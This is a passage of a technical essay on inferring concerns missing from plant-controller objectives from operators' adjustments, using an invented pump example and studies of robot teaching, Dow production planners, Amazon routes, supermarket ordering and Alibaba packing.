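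If the operator would not make the adjustment with a sound bearing but would still make it with no inspection planned, the concern is the bearing. If the reverse is true, the concern is the inspection. An operator who would make the adjustment in both cases either finds each reason enough by itself or has another reason. An operator who would make it in neither case cares about the two reasons only in combination, for example because they do not want an inspector to hear a noisy pump. A weighted sum with separate terms for wear and the inspection would misrepresent that concern, so the engineers would have to choose a different form.

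Asking the operator for a speed is better than asking for a yes or no. If the operator would allow 0.90 with a new bearing, s is zero. If the operator would allow 0.82, the inspection accounts for about half of the cap.

People do not always do what they say they would, so the engineer should write down the operator's answer and compare it with what the operator does on day 21. Some stations can also test the answer sooner by making a real change. If a standby pump with a sound bearing can take over pump A's duty, how the operator treats that pump shows whether the concern is about the bearing. Like FERRET, this test changes one object and keeps the task the same, although the two pumps may also differ in other ways.

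### Choosing which question to ask

An engineer can write the questions by hand when there are two possible reasons, but an algorithm for choosing them helps when there are ten. The two 2026 methods by Merker and colleagues described earlier do this for robots. One uses targeted explanations that name the poorly taught features before requesting new demonstrations, and the other uses targeted questions about pairs of motions.

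Merker and colleagues first tested the targeted explanations on a simulated arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more about the features the robot named. The robot generally recovered the objective faster this way than by asking about randomly chosen features, though the margin depended on which features the teacher had neglected.

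In their study, 12 people each taught the robot under three conditions. In one, they watched the robot carry out its current plan before giving new demonstrations, and they often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn. When the robot named the feature, most people concentrated on it. Showing an operator the controller's planned speeds may likewise be a poor substitute for saying "the controller is unsure how much the bearing matters". But the robot in the study always named the right feature, and naming it did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the motion and two preferred neither.

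Merker and colleagues tested the targeted preference questions in simulations of two tasks, carrying coffee and carrying a utensil past a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The advantage over standard question selection averaged 11.3% after ten questions. It was largest, at 30.8%, after four questions in a case where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction the utensil pointed.

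In the accompanying study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature. Choosing better questions and naming the feature each improved the learned objective, and combining them worked best. People also found explained questions easier to answer, though they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined, because answers focused on that feature contained no information about how to balance it against the others. An engineer who asks only about the bearing could make the same mistake, which is another reason to ask for a speed.

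Both methods consider only the features on their list, so they can miss the real reason on pump A. The standard approach is to ask the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information about the reason, measured in bits by the formula given earlier. Suppose the list contains only wear and the inspection, both are equally likely, and the operator's answers match the true reason 90% of the time.

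| Situation in the question | Answer if the reason is wear | Answer if it is the inspection | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing, visit ahead | Cap | Cap | 0 |
| New bearing, visit ahead | No cap | Cap | 0.53 |
| Worn bearing, no visit | Cap | No cap | 0.53 |
| New bearing, no visit | No cap | No cap | 0 |

Now suppose the real reason is brown water, so the operator would cap the pump in all four situations. The algorithm's first question is about a new bearing with the visit ahead. The operator answers "cap", which raises the probability of the inspection to 90%. The second question is about a worn bearing with no visit. The operator answers "cap" again, and the probability returns to 50% because the algorithm treats one of the answers as a slip. A question about a new bearing with no visit would expose the missing concern, but the algorithm never selects it because both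 reasons on its list predict the same answer.

Engineers can fix this by adding "something else" to the list of reasons, with the prediction that the operator would cap the pump in every situation. If all three reasons are equally likely, asking about a new bearing with no visit provides 0.48 bits of information, as much as either of the other two useful questions. Engineers can also make it a rule to ask what the operator would do if none of the listed reasons applied.

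Shortening the list automatically can create the same problem. To remove irrelevant features, Merker and colleagues ask a language model whether a typical person would consider each one necessary, and tell it to answer no if the feature's importance is unclear. This rule saves people from pointless questions about a fork on the table, but on a plant it could remove an inspection that matters only a few days a year.

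### An acceptance procedure

If these questions don't rule out a feature, it is ready for testing but not yet for use. The operator's cap stays in force throughout the tests. The steps proposed below are based on the errors described so far and are not a proven protocol.

| Step | On pump A | Result that stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| Written prediction | With a new bearing and the visit still ahead, operators will run the pump at 0.87 to 0.93 | The speed is outside that range, or a rival explanation predicts the same range |
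| Held-out equipment and dates | Predict operators' speeds on pumps and in months that engineers did not use to build the feature | The new objective predicts no better than the old one, or it slows pumps with sound bearings |
| Operator review | Operators from every shift see the speeds the feature would set | Someone identifies a condition in which a speed would be unsafe, or nobody can say what ends the reason |
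| Shadow running | The controller calculates and records a speed but does not apply it | It would have slowed a sound pump, or it differs from operators' choices more than the present controller does |
| Limited release | One pump for two weeks, at speeds between 0.70 and 0.90 | An interlock trips, the speed swings back and forth, or operators override the controller more often than before |
| Removal | A technician sets z to 0 after the repair | The pump does not return to 0.90, or operators cap it again |

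Engineers should write and date the prediction before anyone looks at the result, because afterwards it is easy to interpret a speed of 0.82 as support for whichever reason they already favoured. The range in the table allows three times the 0.01 scatter in operators' earlier choices, but excludes the 0.75 expected if the inspection were the reason. If the speed fell between the two ranges, the engineers would go back and consider both reasons together.

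Testing on held-out equipment means leaving whole pumps out of the training data, rather than random hours from every pump. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies of detecting bearing faults from vibration, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when models were tested on bearings absent from the training data. A model can learn to recognise an individual bearing and associate it with its fault label. The paper demonstrates this with synthetic data in which no method can exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. Simple classifiers scored above that limit when the same bearings appeared in the training and test data.

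The mistake remains common. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one did not explain its method. Some of the drop in the earlier studies could have come from training on fewer bearings, so Vieira and colleagues also compared test sets while keeping the trained model fixed. They do not count it as a leak when a bearing is sound in the training data and worn in the test data, because remembering the bearing would then produce the wrong answer. Pump A's repair can therefore serve as a fair test.

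The held-out dates should include a different season, to avoid the earlier error with the tariff model. With only ten held-out bearings, the wear flag could be correct for all of them and still have a true error rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Some plants are legally required to carry out a review similar to operator review. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA (2020), requires employers with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to follow written procedures before they change a process's technology, equipment or operating procedures. They must establish the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, how long it is needed and who must authorise it, and they must inform and train the affected operators before start-up. The listed chemicals include chlorine, with a threshold of 1,500 pounds, so the rule may be relevant to some water works.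 Even where the rule does not apply, it is useful to ask the same questions about a new feature, particularly how long it is needed. Reviewers should also check that the feature does not teach the controller something it must never learn, such as running more cleanly while a regulator takes samples.

Shadow running has to last until the wear flag changes on at least one pump. While every bearing is sound, the old and new objectives both give 0.90, so even months of agreement would not be evidence for the new one. As a rough guide to how long this may take, ENEOS had operators review its controller's recommendations for six months before the controller moved any valves.

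But shadow running can't reveal problems that the controller would cause by acting. For example, a wear flag based on vibration could clear whenever the pump slows and return whenever it speeds up, so the speed would swing back and forth. This fault appears only when the controller sets the speed, so the next step is a release limited to one pump. This also limits the cost of a mistake. Slowing one sound pump to 0.75 for two weeks would cost 8.4, compared with 168 for twenty pumps.

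The last step is to reset the wear flag after the repair, so that the feature stops affecting the controller when the reason for it ends. If operators cap the pump again, the repair may have failed or they may have had another reason all along, and the new cap becomes a held adjustment.

If a plant removes the wear term completely, for instance because it replaces its pumps, it should keep the wear flag in the historical data so that engineers can exclude the flagged weeks from every later fit. The records from pump A still contain weeks at 0.75. Without z to explain those weeks, an algorithm would again fit them with an energy weight of 1/3, and the controller would slow the new pumps.

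## Three cases in which people's changes exposed a missing term

Pump A is an invented example, so it can't show whether real decisions reveal missing concerns, but three studies of people at work provide better evidence. Production planners at a Dow chemical plant kept more stock than the cost of holding it justified. Supermarket managers moved orders that an automated system had scheduled, and warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, chose larger boxes than the software prescribed. In each case, researchers traced at least part of the deviation to something the original objective left out.

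### Production planning at Dow

The plant's one production unit makes eight products in a fixed order. A campaign is a series of batches of one product, and a cycle consists of one campaign for each product. Planners decide how long each campaign lasts. The only cost they can readily quantify is that of holding stock, so Dixit and colleagues used it alone as their baseline objective. This baseline consistently predicted much lower stock levels than the planners had chosen.

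An interview with a planner suggested six more terms. Four of them penalise stock outside a desired range: too low or too high, at the start or the end of a campaign. Another penalises cycles that are too long or too short, and the last one counts gaps in production. The full objective is

Σₖ αₖ ρₖ Cₖ

where Cₖ is one of the seven costs, αₖ is its unknown weight and ρₖ is a fixed factor that puts large and small costs on a common scale. Because of this scaling, the researchers could compare the fitted weights directly.

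The researchers fitted the weights by minimising the suboptimality loss, the gap between a decision's weighted cost and the lowest available. Suppose a planner chooses a plan with a holding cost of 10 and a shortage cost of 2, while another feasible plan has costs of 6 and 5. If both weights are 1, the chosen plan costs 12 and the alternative costs 11, so the loss is at least 1. Raising the shortage weight to 2 changes the totals to 14 and 16, which makes the chosen plan better, as does any shortage weight above 4/3.

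There are too many feasible plans to compare them all. The algorithm therefore chooses weights, finds the best plan under them, adds that plan to its list of comparisons and fits the weights again. It does this up to 20 times. The researchers could have minimised the difference between the predicted and actual plans instead, but the algorithm would have had to satisfy all the scheduling constraints for every predicted plan while fitting the weights, which becomes much slower as the number of plans grows.

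The company provided 70 historical plans, each covering 200 time periods. The researchers split the plans randomly five times, each time using 50 for training and 20 for testing. Several planners had written the plans, but the researchers treated them as one decision-maker. The error in predicted stock levels fell when they added the four stock-range terms to holding cost, and fell again when they added cycle length and production gaps.

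They then turned the patterns in the weights into eleven statements about how planners think and discussed them with an expert planner, who accepted nine. The table shows the patterns from the seven-term objective.

| Pattern in the weights | Researchers' interpretation | Planner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cost has a weight of zero | Planners do not consider it directly | True |
| Low stock has a much higher weight than high stock | Shortages matter more than surpluses | True |
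| Low stock has a higher weight at the end of a campaign than at the start | Planners pay more attention to the end | False |
| Cycle length and production gaps both have fairly high weights | Planners want regular cycles and little idle time | True |
| Production gaps have a lower weight than low stock | Planners balance gaps against stock levels | False |

Holding stock can still cost money even though its fitted weight is zero. The planner explained that planners keep stock within the desired ranges and never calculate holding costs. The upper ends of those ranges already discourage excess stock, so adding a holding cost may have explained little more. The fitting method also penalises the sum of the weights, which tends to push the weight of a redundant term to exactly zero. If engineers concluded from the zero that stock was free and also removed the upper ends of the ranges, nothing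 in the objective would stop stock from building up.

### Two conclusions the planner rejected

The planner said that planners look at stock at both the start and end of a campaign. If either matters more, it is the start, because planners can still change the end when they update the plan. The seven-term objective wrongly gave more weight to the end, even though it made the best predictions of the three versions tested so far.

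The model's predictions became less accurate towards the end of the 200 periods. The planner agreed that planners put less effort into those periods, because firm orders exist only for the first few periods and the rest of the plan will change. The researchers then fitted separate weights for each block of 50 periods. Low stock at the start of a campaign now had a higher weight than low stock at the end, especially in the early blocks, as the planner had said it should. Using one weight per term had probably hidden this difference by averaging over near and distant periods.

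The separate weights also showed that planners' priorities changed over the horizon. Avoiding low stock at the start of a campaign mattered most in the early periods, and regular cycles mattered more later. The planner accepted both findings. In the early periods, planners will stretch or shorten a cycle to deal with actual orders, but in later periods, regular cycles help them prepare for demand they can't yet predict.

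The planner also said that planners do not weigh production gaps against stock levels, because idling the plant is very rarely worthwhile. The penalty on gaps should therefore have been much higher than the fitted one. Dixit and colleagues suggest that a few short gaps in the historical plans kept the fitted penalty low, since a very high penalty would have ruled those gaps out. They do not know why the gaps occurred. If the cause was something outside the model, an unrecorded reason made a known concern look less important, which is misattribution in real industrial data. A planning tool that used the fitted penalty might idle the plant to avoid a little excess stock. If the reason for each gap had been recorded, the researchers could have excluded the affected periods.

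### What the Dow study leaves unproven

Letting the weights vary by product as well as by time improved the predictions again. With seven terms, four blocks and eight products, this version could have as many as 224 weights, fitted to 50 plans. Training took about 17 hours, compared with about 50 minutes for the original seven weights. The planner agreed that some products get more attention than others, but nobody told the researchers whether the fitted weights matched the products' real priorities. A high weight on a product's low stock could also mean that the company regularly underestimates demand for it.

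One planner judged all eleven statements, although several had written the plans. Agreeing with a plausible statement is also easier than stating the same priority unprompted, so the two rejections may be more informative than the nine acceptances. In a stronger test, several planners would rank the terms before seeing the weights.

As with the bearing data, random splits may make the predictions look better than they are, because planners revise their plans regularly and successive plans probably overlap. Testing on a later block of plans would avoid this.

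The plans also record intentions, since the plant carries out only the first few periods before planners revise the rest. A planner can schedule a regular cycle five months ahead without giving anything up, whereas an operator who caps a pump immediately reduces its flow. Clamps like this may therefore be better evidence of what people will give up, but there are far fewer of them.

### Testing the method where the answer is known

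The Dow study can't measure how far its fitted weights are from the planners' true weights, because nobody knows the true weights. In a companion paper, *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on artificial planners whose objectives they had chosen.

One artificial planner scheduled 15 products at three facilities over 30 days. It maximised total return but never made more than five products at any facility. The researchers fitted an objective with three terms, of which the planner used only total return. When the objective left out the five-product rule, all three weights came out at 1.00. The researchers then added candidate limits of 1 to 15 products at each facility. The weight on total return rose to 48.80, the other two stayed at 1.00, and the limit of five received a large weight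 at all three facilities.

Holani and colleagues attribute the equal weights to the fitting process making the objective nearly flat. If every plan scores about the same, no plan looks very suboptimal, even one the objective can't explain. The value 1.00 was probably the lowest the fit allowed, since the two irrelevant terms had that value both times. If all the weights in a fit are at the lower bound, a rule may be missing.

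The omission also caused large prediction errors when the limit on products was strict, because no mixture of the three terms could make the artificial planner stop at five products. These errors make the missing rule easier to notice than on pump A, where a wrong energy weight reproduces the cap exactly.

A second artificial planner assigned workers to shifts. It respected one worker's wish to avoid late shifts, but only when demand was low. The method roughly recovered this pattern. On average, the observed schedules were within 0.11% of the lowest cost under the fitted objective, but the predicted schedules differed from them by 5.54%. Engineers should check both figures, because many schedules can have almost the same cost and a small suboptimality loss does not guarantee that a controller will choose what the person would have chosen.

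The companion paper also includes a test on delivery routes that real people drove for Amazon in several American cities. The researchers trained on 6,112 routes and tested on 3,072. An objective that minimises distance predicts the routes imperfectly, because drivers tend to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting the next. The researchers added rules that reward staying within a group, at two levels of grouping. In the table, a lower score means the predicted route is closer to the real one.

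| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.0633 |
| Distance and grouping rules | 0.0573 |
| Fitted travel costs, no grouping rules | 0.0571 |
| Fitted travel costs and grouping rules | 0.0533 |

The two middle rows have almost equal scores because adjusting the cost of travel between each pair of zones made up for the missing rules. But without the rules, the routes still crossed between the smaller groups 11% to 18% more often than real drivers did, and between the larger groups 24% to 32% more often. With the rules, the number of crossings was within 6% of the real number. A plant could run a similar check by comparing the predicted and actual counts of a pattern that operators would recognise, such as a pump returning to its normal speed after a repair.

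Adding a third level of grouping made the predictions slightly worse, so more rules do not always help. The grouping rules describe the drivers' habit without explaining it. Drivers might group zones because of parking, how the van is loaded or familiarity with the streets, and each reason would stop applying under different conditions.

### Store managers who moved automated orders

Automated ordering systems in supermarkets recommend when to restock each product and how much to order. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied a chain whose system was designed to minimise cost but did not account for the work of handling deliveries in the store. Managers could change the system's recommendations, and data on 19,417 product-store combinations from five stores showed that they consistently brought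 orders forward from busy days to quieter ones.

The researchers used regression to identify which products the managers treated this way. The size of a delivery case relative to average demand helped explain the changes, as did shelf space, product variety, uncertainty in demand and errors in estimating its seasonal pattern. The results suggested that managers were accounting for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that a better-stocked shelf could bring, both of which the system ignored.

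Such changes can be used to estimate the cost of handling. Suppose holding a case for one day costs 0.05. A manager who moves a case from Saturday to Thursday adds 0.10 in holding cost, so avoiding the work on Saturday must be worth at least 0.10 to that manager. If the manager never moves cases three days earlier, avoiding that work is probably worth less than 0.15. An algorithm with no term for handling could explain the early orders only by lowering the holding cost, which would encourage extra stock all week.

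Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that adjusts the automated orders using what they had learned from managers' changes. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with similar average stock. It drew on the management coefficients theory, which holds that experienced managers make good decisions on average but apply their own rules inconsistently. A formula fitted to their past decisions can therefore do better than the managers. This supports learning from many adjustments, because a single one may reflect inconsistency as much as expertise.

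The reported improvement is in workload and stock, so it does not show that sales rose. The two missing factors are hard to separate, because ordering early can both avoid work on a busy day and fill the shelf before the rush. The researchers note that managers may depart from the recommendations because their own incentives differ from the system's objective. For example, a manager who has to find staff for Saturday may care more about Saturday's workload than the company does. The regression can help identify that concern, but the company still has to decide how much weight to give it.

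Changed orders are not always evidence of a missing cost. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 seminar abstract about a field experiment on another ordering system, attributes managers' changes to behavioural biases. The managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The pattern of changes can help distinguish the two explanations. If handling cost is the reason, managers should move orders away from busy days, especially for products that take more work to unpack. A general habit of postponing orders would not depend on the day or the product.

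### Warehouse workers who chose larger boxes

Alibaba's packing software assigns items to boxes and specifies the order in which workers pack them. Its original objective was mainly to use as much of each box's volume as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. These departures increased packing time.

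The researchers identified two reasons for the changes. Sometimes workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they could not follow a complicated instruction exactly, or chose not to. For example, an item that fits into a small box on the screen may take several attempts to pack. The original objective had no term for that difficulty.

Sun and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict when workers were likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They did not try to infer the workers' objective. They randomly assigned orders to the original or the revised algorithm. Among the packages the model picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

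The model was good at finding difficult packages. According to Dinalog's slide summary of the study, about three-quarters of all switches were to larger boxes, which would be about 4.4% of packages overall. The rate in the selected group was 29.5%, nearly seven times as high.

Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that a revision caused an improvement, because assignment to the two algorithms was random. Busy days and experienced workers should have been spread evenly between them, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. But workers still changed nearly a quarter of the selected packages, and the measured savings apply only to the selected packages. Larger boxes also use more cardboard and vehicle space, which reduces the benefit of faster packing. The university news article *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reported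 that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, but this was a projection published while the paper was still under revision.

Predicting what people will change is riskier on a plant than in the warehouse, where a wrong prediction wastes one oversized box and doesn't affect the next package. If a plant controller slowed pump A before operators could cap it, the number of caps would fall even if the pump stayed slow after the repair.

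Complexity also needs a different fix than missing information does. If an operator overrides a controller because its sequence of valve movements is too complicated to supervise, engineers should simplify the movements or add a penalty for complexity.

### Evidence from live process loops

None of these three cases involved a live process loop. Dixit and colleagues believe their study is the first to use inverse optimisation on real production-planning data to learn planners' objectives.

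Live plants provide evidence for separate parts of finding and adding a missing concern. The published accounts of the ENEOS controller describe no new term that came from operators' interventions. The refinery tool that prices tightened limits does not infer why operators tightened them. The process-control method that infers a reward from recorded actions has run only on simulated reactors. No algorithm in these examples inferred a missing concern from operators' adjustments and then used it to control a loop.

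The success at Dow may not carry over to a control loop. The researchers attribute their reasonable accuracy from only 50 plans to knowing all the scheduling constraints, so they had to learn only the weights. A control loop also needs a model of how the plant responds over time, and an error in that model can look like a preference. Each Dow plan set the production schedule for 200 periods, while a clamp provides one number.

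A plant could randomly assign decisions to algorithms, as the packing study did, but it would need a measure of success other than the override rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overrides from 29.5% to 23.8%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 940 independent decisions under each algorithm. A large warehouse can collect those quickly, but a plant where operators face 100 such decisions a year would need almost 19 years.

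The speeds operators choose contain much more information than a count of overrides, so a few decisions on each pump were enough to tell pumps A and B apart. A trial could therefore switch between the old and new objectives in randomly chosen weeks, within limits the operators have approved. It would compare the controller's speed with the one an operator would choose. The operator should name that speed before seeing the controller's, because people may accept a tolerable setting they would not have picked themselves.
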